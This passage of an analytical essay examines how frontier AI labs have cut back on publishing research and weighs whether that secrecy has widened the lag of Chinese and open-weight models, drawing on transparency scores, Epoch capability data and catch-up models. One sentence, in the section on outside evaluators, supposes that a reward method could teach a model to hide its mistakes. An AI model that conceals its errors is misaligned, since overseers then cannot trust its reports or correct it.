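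DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company also held back results in which Google's models did badly and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such papers would have taught a rival little about how to build a model, so protecting trade secrets explains only part of why DeepMind withheld research.

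Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one current researcher could not imagine Google releasing the transformer paper today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that another source called a ban on publishing "a career killer" and that some researchers left over it. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy changed after it merged with Google Brain in 2023. The scientists were anonymous, and those who left may have been unhappy with the company, but the two sides disagree mainly about how much the policy changed.

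A six-month delay in publication has a fairly mild effect on competitors. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a competitor that gets every method six months late needs about 1.7 times as much compute for the same result. A paper that never comes out could put a competitor much further behind, and outsiders don't know how many such papers there are.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that under the new rules it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily. DeepMind had already become less open with AlphaFold 3, which it published in May 2024 without the code. Many scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later.

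### Meta

In February 2024, Albergotti called Meta the "lone outlier" among the big developers because it still published its research and let others download its Llama models. That July, Meta published a paper of more than 90 pages on Llama 3.1, covering the training compute, the mixture of training text and even how often the chips failed.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that Meta released Llama 4's weights in April 2025 without a technical report. The weights show how the model is designed but much less about how Meta trained it. That July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

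### Scoring the companies

The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company discloses its model's architecture or the energy used in training. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

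The fall partly reflects changes in what the index measured and which companies it covered. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and the team deliberately made several items stricter. Seven companies reported on themselves, down from 14 the year before, and companies that do this tend to score higher. The 2025 index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored in the bottom half. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the drop.

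The year 2024 was also unusual. The average rose that year from 37 in 2023, largely because companies released new information, on about 17 items each, in their reports to the index. The scores therefore rose and then fell, rather than declining steadily.

Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, drops that are probably too large for the new items alone to explain. Google's fell by six and Anthropic's by five, which could easily come from the changed criteria. The clearest evidence of reduced disclosure is a company no longer publishing something it used to publish. For example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

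Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), part of its AI Index, reports that the frontier labs have stopped disclosing parameter counts, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. The largest reported parameter counts stayed near 1 trillion for three years while training compute kept growing, but this may only be because developers no longer report the size of their biggest models.

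Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four were fully open-source, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index. These figures cover only 2025, so they don't show whether companies shared more in earlier years.

### Start-ups that publish no papers

In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, and his colleagues searched for papers from all 317 AI start-ups that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author worked at the company, which usually means that the company did a large part of the work. They found 2,077 papers, a third of them preprints.

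More than half of the AI startups in one study had never published a research paper, according to Xu Yue's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had published five or more papers that the study counted.

The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their methods. OpenAI's post on o1 would not have counted. The study also leaves out Google and Meta because they are not start-ups. Many of the 317 start-ups probably build products on other companies' models and have few methods of their own to publish. The study shows how little start-ups publish in journals and preprints overall, but it does not show whether they publish less than they used to.

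Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, thinks it matters less whether a company publishes in a journal or on a blog than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and extend its work. By that standard, a blog post with code, like the one that introduced rotary position embedding, is more open than a journal article without code.

### What the labs still publish

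Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford HAI, told Albergotti that big technology companies still published many papers, but that the papers were less likely to explain how the most advanced models work. The 2025 transparency scores show a similar split between subjects. The table gives the share of items in each area for which a company disclosed enough to earn a point.

| Company and model | Model information | Training compute | Risks | Safety measures in the model |
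|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 75% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 75% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 75% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a lot about risks and almost nothing about design, while the three developers of open-weight models did roughly the opposite. Each area has only four to nine items, so a single answer can change a score by up to 25 points, but the contrast is larger than that could explain.

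The main safety document is the system card or model card, which describes a model's tests and known dangers, but developers don't always publish it on time. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one and that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch. Critics also found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 too short.

Labs can also use an embargo to delay publishing a method until it no longer gives much of an advantage. A few large companies still describe recent work in detail, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1.

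### Have Chinese labs become more closed?

DeepSeek and Moonshot have published much more about their methods than OpenAI or Anthropic. Their reports on V3, R1 and Kimi k1.5 gave formulas and described training stages and failed approaches.

DeepSeek and Alibaba are less open about data than about design, and each earned only 17% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data. A company might keep this secret because good data is hard to assemble, because it fears lawsuits, or because it trained on the answers of a competitor's model. A company that is open about design may also be unwilling to answer outsiders' questions. When Wan and colleagues asked companies to take part in the index, Baidu and the start-up 01.AI declined, and Zhipu did not reply.

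There is no clear sign that Chinese labs as a group became more secretive in 2026, but the evidence is thin. The index did not score DeepSeek or Alibaba before 2025, so its scores can't show a trend. In July 2026 Moonshot still disclosed Kimi K3's parameter count, which the American frontier labs no longer do for their best models. Alibaba had already become somewhat less open in September 2025, when it released Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only as a paid service.

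DeepSeek may come under pressure to publish less now that it has sought outside investors. In 2024, when it had none, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that the company lost nothing by publishing, because secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work.

### Why a lab would publish or keep quiet

Google's transformer paper has become a warning to other companies about publishing. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Alberta, says Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid for it. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still profit from it because a patent protects the drug. But Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance.

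This mattered less when the methods earned little money. But after ChatGPT's success in late 2022, investors pressed Google to catch up with OpenAI. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive reacted as if the question were crazy. Lawsuits give labs another reason to keep quiet, at least about their data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in 2025.

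The safety argument for secrecy is that published methods help everyone, including careless developers, build dangerous models sooner. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks research may speed up the development of dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. Secrecy can slow other developers, but the lab that made the discovery can still use it.

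Recruitment is the strongest commercial reason to publish. For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. Researchers' departures from DeepMind suggest that companies can lose staff by breaking this promise, though OpenAI and Anthropic have hired many researchers without publishing their main methods. High pay and access to huge numbers of chips apparently make up for much of the recognition that researchers lose by not publishing.

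A lab that publishes can also benefit from other people's improvements, as Google did after it released BERT. When a lab keeps its work secret, both it and universities lose this help. Josh Albrecht of the start-up Imbue told Albergotti that secrecy had "put a damper on academic investigations", and that most of the successful AI companies had built on work from Google or universities.

Labs that are behind have more reason to be open than leaders do. They need attention and outside help, and they have fewer secrets that a leader would want. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Microsoft fit this pattern, which suggests that any of them might publish less if it took the lead.

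Wan and colleagues think companies' own choices matter more than industry-wide incentives, because scores vary so widely. IBM scored 95 and let outsiders inspect its training data. But IBM and the other two top scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and do not compete to build the most capable model, so their openness doesn't show that OpenAI could disclose as much without helping its rivals.

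### Control over outside evaluators

Companies can also share information with a few outsiders instead of the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on this kind of private disclosure. Much of what the public learns then depends on what those outsiders are allowed to publish.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

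The companies worried most that evaluators working inside a lab could take what they learned to a competitor. To prevent this, the two sides discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. A company might take similar precautions against losing secrets through its own staff.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over entire reports.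 It normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators may say so if it cuts a lot.

Such cuts are hard for outsiders to judge because a fact about training can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, if a lab's reward method teaches a model to hide its mistakes, an evaluator would want to warn people about the method, but the lab might not want competitors to know how it trains its models. Reuters cited another person familiar with past dealings as saying that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

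## How far followers lag, and whether secrecy has widened the gap

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about one month to nine. Much of this disagreement comes from which tests people use and what they count as catching up. That makes it hard to tell whether secrecy has slowed followers down, because a change of two or three months in the estimated lag could easily come from how the lag was measured.

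### Lags in months

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 7 points. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months and an average gap of 8 points.

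Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. This result differs from the open-weight comparison even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that Llama 3.1 is American, so it counts as an open-weight model but not as a Chinese one. Another is that Epoch used a stricter standard for a match when comparing countries.

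The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, based on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also called V4 the most capable Chinese model so far in these fields. Two of the benchmarks used private questions. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones.

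### One model, three lags

The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as a match. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scores 149.2 in the ECI data Epoch AI published in September. Its lag starts on the day an American lab released a model that V4 did not match. The table applies three definitions of a match to the same scores.

| V4 counts as matching a model if | Best American model it matches | First one it doesn't match | Lag |
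|---|---|---|---|
| It scores at least as high | o3-pro (147.5) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| It scores no more than one point lower | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6.5 months |
| The other model isn't significantly better | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | About 5 months |

Epoch used the one-point rule to compare countries and a version of the significance rule for open-weight models. The last row is approximate because it uses the published error ranges instead of Epoch's full calculation.

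The same choice explains most of a puzzle in Epoch's figures for early 2026. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Epoch reported a lag of four months. It resamples the benchmark scores to make many slightly different versions of the index, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. Epoch says the lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. The remaining month could come from the pace of progress. Between August 2025 and April 2026 the best score rose by 16 or 17 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about six months.

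The open-weight lag may not have grown between Epoch's two reports, because their methods differ slightly and the interval around the earlier figure includes four months.

### Why percentages are hard to interpret

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

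Such percentages depend on where a scale starts. Epoch sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In August 2026 the best American model scored 162.5 and the best Chinese one 157.3, a gap of 3.2%. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same two models would have scored 62.5 and 57.3, and the gap would have been 8.2%.

The AI Index has based its comparison on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena's ratings also have an arbitrary starting point, so a percentage gap between two ratings doesn't measure how much less the Chinese model can do than the American one. If the American model leads with a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

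### The newest figures

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, shortened the Chinese lag. scaling01 estimated that the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the second index, so it measures mathematics and long, difficult work less well.

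These lags measure how long ago an American model was as good as K3 is now. The time until a Chinese lab matches today's best American model can be longer. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would score about 161, and projected that Moonshot and Zhipu would each take almost nine months to reach that score.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models four months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months and named export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the causes. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a follower's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model. A country can therefore be five months behind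 in July and nine months behind in November without any change in how fast ideas spread.

### How much compute explains

A lag in months does not show whether a follower lacks ideas or chips. Researchers at MIT tried to separate the two in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They had each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, which they adjusted for guessing. If y is the adjusted score and C is training compute, their equation is:

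ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term covers improvements that all developers share, and the developer term covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

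Any of these terms can be converted into compute. Microsoft's developer term is 1.41, so its models perform as if they had been trained with this many times as much compute as those of a typical small developer:

10^(1.41 / 0.79) ≈ 60

The largest developer advantage was about 61-fold, while DeepSeek's was 2.3-fold. Shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After the equation accounted for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

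At the frontier, compute mattered far more. The researchers attributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute, and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These were the best models in the first and last periods they studied. GPT-4.5's log-odds were about 2.5 higher. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3. On this evidence, OpenAI's secrets played only a small part in its lead.

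That conclusion is uncertain, partly because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. The researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a large model that xAI released later. If the true figure were a tenth as high, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and other factors would have to account for more of the improvement. Compute was still the main factor when the researchers repeated their analysis without these outside estimates, but that test left out most of the models that matter here.

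The estimates are also least certain for the most secretive companies. OpenAI's developer term is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, and Anthropic's is 0.74 with a standard error of 0.66. Taken literally, these terms imply roughly tenfold advantages, but the data are also consistent with no advantage or one of more than a hundredfold.

A developer's advantage is also not necessarily secret. Microsoft and Nvidia had the two largest advantages, and both have published a good deal about how they trained their models. Some of their advantage came from distillation. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger OpenAI models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, which the study uses as an example of an efficient small model, by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and then training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. The compute figure for Minitron covers only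 this last step.

The study also left out reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. When the researchers added ten of them, frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute. The sample ends in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming standard, so it can't show how much of an advantage secret methods for training them have given labs since then.

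Finally, in the equation, each developer's advantage is the same at every scale. If a company had a secret method that helped only in very large training runs, much of its benefit would appear as a benefit of compute. This could be a serious error, because many of the most valuable methods work better at scale. The study makes it likely that followers need more chips to catch up, but it can't show that the leaders' secrets are worth little.

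### A simple catch-up model

The economist Li Gan's paper on a possible pause in AI development, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), contains a useful model of how a follower catches up. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader, and it learns faster when it is further behind:

follower's progress = a + δG

Here a is the progress from the follower's own research, G is its gap behind the leader, and δ is the rate of spread, the share of the gap that learning from the leader would close per unit of time. If the leader advances at a speed of v, the gap settles where both move equally fast:

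G = (v − a) / δ

Suppose the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, the follower's own research adds 8, and δ is 1 per year. The gap settles at 6 points, or about five months of the leader's progress, because at that distance the follower also gains 14 points a year, 8 from its own research and 6 from the leader.

If secrecy halved the rate of spread, the gap would eventually double to 12 points, but it would be only 8.4 points after one year and 9.8 after two. A recent change in publishing may therefore not have had its full effect yet.

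But a gap of 12 points could have other causes. With the rate of spread still at 1, the gap would also settle at 12 if the leader sped up from 14 to 20 points a year because it had bought more chips, or if the follower's own research slowed from 8 points a year to 2. Test scores alone can't show which of these happened.

The model also treats everything a follower gets from the leader as one flow. But a lab's products can make its abilities easier to distill even as the lab makes its methods harder to learn. The rate of spread measured from test scores could then stay the same while methods spread more slowly.

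Gan's figures come from a scenario, not measurements. In it, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped making any progress, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. For a six-month gap to take 12 months to close, about 81% of the follower's progress must initially come from the leader. If real followers depend that much on leaders, secrecy could slow them considerably.

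### Published and withheld ideas

Method lags are a more direct test of whether secrecy has widened the gap. The table compares ideas that their inventors published with two that they at first described only in outline.

| Idea | What the inventor disclosed | First comparable version elsewhere | Lag after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | Paper, code and weights | Baidu's ERNIE | 6 months |
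| GPT-3 (2020) | Detailed paper | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months |
| Switch Transformer (2021) | Detailed paper | Alibaba's M6-T | 4 months |
| Rotary position embedding (2021) | Blog post and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Under 3 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Results and an outline | RoseTTAFold | About 7 months |
| Training for reasoning, o1 (2024) | Product and an outline | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks |

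Counted this way, withholding the details made no obvious difference to the lag. The gap between o1-preview and DeepSeek's first reasoning model was shorter than most of the gaps between a full paper and another follower's version.

The count leaves out the time before disclosure, though. Counted from OpenAI's Q* project, the lag for reasoning models was at least a year. OpenAI also waited four months to publish the GPT-3 paper, and including that delay would lengthen the GPT-3 lag from seven months to 11. OpenAI seems to have gained more time by keeping its work secret before launching o1 than by withholding the recipe afterward.

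Six ideas are far too few for a firm conclusion. They differed greatly in difficulty and cost, and one of them, AlphaFold 2, isn't a language-model method. DeepSeek had also probably started working on reasoning before o1 came out.

The more serious problem is that the table can include only ideas that people outside the lab have learned of. A training method that OpenAI or Anthropic has used privately for three years would have a very long lag, but nobody could include it. The published ideas have a similar bias because the table omits those that no other lab picked up, but anyone can find and count those papers.

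### Before and after the labs stopped publishing

Another test is whether rivals took longer to match OpenAI once it disclosed less. DeepMind passed GPT-3 within seven months. OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4, and in Epoch's scores no other lab passed it for almost a year. The longer delay would fit with secrecy slowing rivals down. But Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so rivals had to buy many more chips, which could also explain the delay.

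The ECI data begin in 2023, the year OpenAI stopped describing its models, so they include no earlier period for comparison. But they do cover the period when Google and Meta also became less open. The table, based on Epoch's September 2026 data, shows the time until another lab released a higher-scoring model.

| Leading model | Released | Passed by another American lab after | Passed by a Chinese lab after |
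|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 12 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 18 months (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 4 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | 4 months (DeepSeek-R1) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 3 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7 months (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 7 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 9 months (Kimi K2.5) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8 months (GLM-5.1) |
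| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 month (GPT-5.2) | 6 months (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 4 months (Claude Opus 4.8) | 5 months (Kimi K3) |

Some of these models won by less than a point, which is within the index's margin of error. If scores within one point count as a match, for example, xAI's Grok 4 matched o3 after three months. The scores also stop in August 2026, before the frontier labs' autumn releases.

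The American column is the better test of secrecy, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have plenty of chips. Their lags show no upward trend after GPT-4, even though all three companies now disclose little about their best models. Either they invent similar methods independently or their secrets get out. Employees move easily between labs in California, so the result may not apply to a company in Beijing or Hangzhou.

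Chinese labs fell further behind in 2025. Their lag grew from four months to nine, then shrank to five by July 2026. The gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from 3 points at the end of January 2025 to 11 at the end of April 2026, then fell to 5 after Kimi K3 came out.

Secrecy could explain the widening, because Google DeepMind and Meta were disclosing less by the spring of 2025. But it doesn't easily explain the later narrowing, since the American labs did not become more open in 2026. In the catch-up model, a change in the rate of spread moves the gap gradually, whereas the release of Kimi K3 cut it by several points in a day. Swings of this size probably depend more on when each company finishes a large training run.

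The gap in points has also widened partly because the frontier is advancing faster. A seven-month lag amounted to about 3.5 points at the pace before reasoning models and amounts to about 8 now.

### What else could have moved the gap

Compute is the largest complication, because a chip shortage could by itself explain more than the measured lag. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's shortage set it back about 14 months. Chinese labs trail by less than that on most tests, so something must be making up for their lack of chips.

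Distillation is one factor that could hide the effect of secrecy. If unpublished methods set Chinese labs back four months, but training on Claude's answers gained them four months, their lag would not change, and an observer would wrongly conclude that secrecy had no effect.

Chinese labs also reduce the effect of American secrecy by publishing their own methods. DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 gave Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu detailed recipes that they could no longer get from OpenAI or Google. The exchange of published methods now favors the American labs, which can read DeepSeek's reports but publish few of their own.

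Unreleased models complicate the comparison further. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and leading labs sometimes hold back their best models. A lab that keeps a model to itself for six months has a longer lead than any public index shows, whether or not it also has secret methods.

### The case for each answer

Secrecy may have widened the gap because labs can develop ideas privately before launching a product, as OpenAI did for months with reasoning models. A frontier lab that publishes nothing can have several such projects under way at once. The measured lags would then be too short, because they rely on public tests that open-weight models do relatively well on, on scores raised by distillation, and on the models that American labs have chosen to release. The clearest rise in the Chinese lag, from four months to nine, also came as Google and Meta were disclosing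 less.

The opposing argument is that rivals catch up quickly once they know what is possible. DeepSeek followed o1-preview in ten weeks without a paper, faster than Baidu followed BERT with the code and weights available. Well-funded American labs keep passing one another within a few months, although none of them explains its best models. The Chinese lag has both grown and shrunk while secrecy has only increased, and it was shorter in July 2026 than a year earlier. Chip shortages are a simpler explanation for most of the remaining lag.

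The second case fits the public data better, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in them. In the catch-up example, cutting the rate of spread by a quarter widens the gap from 6 points to 8, which adds less than two months to the lag. Changing the definition of a match moved DeepSeek V4's lag by more than three months. Secrecy could therefore have delayed followers by a month or two without a detectable effect on the scores. If it had delayed them by a year, the American labs would probably not keep overtaking each other so quickly, and the Chinese labs would have to be getting a lot of help from distillation.
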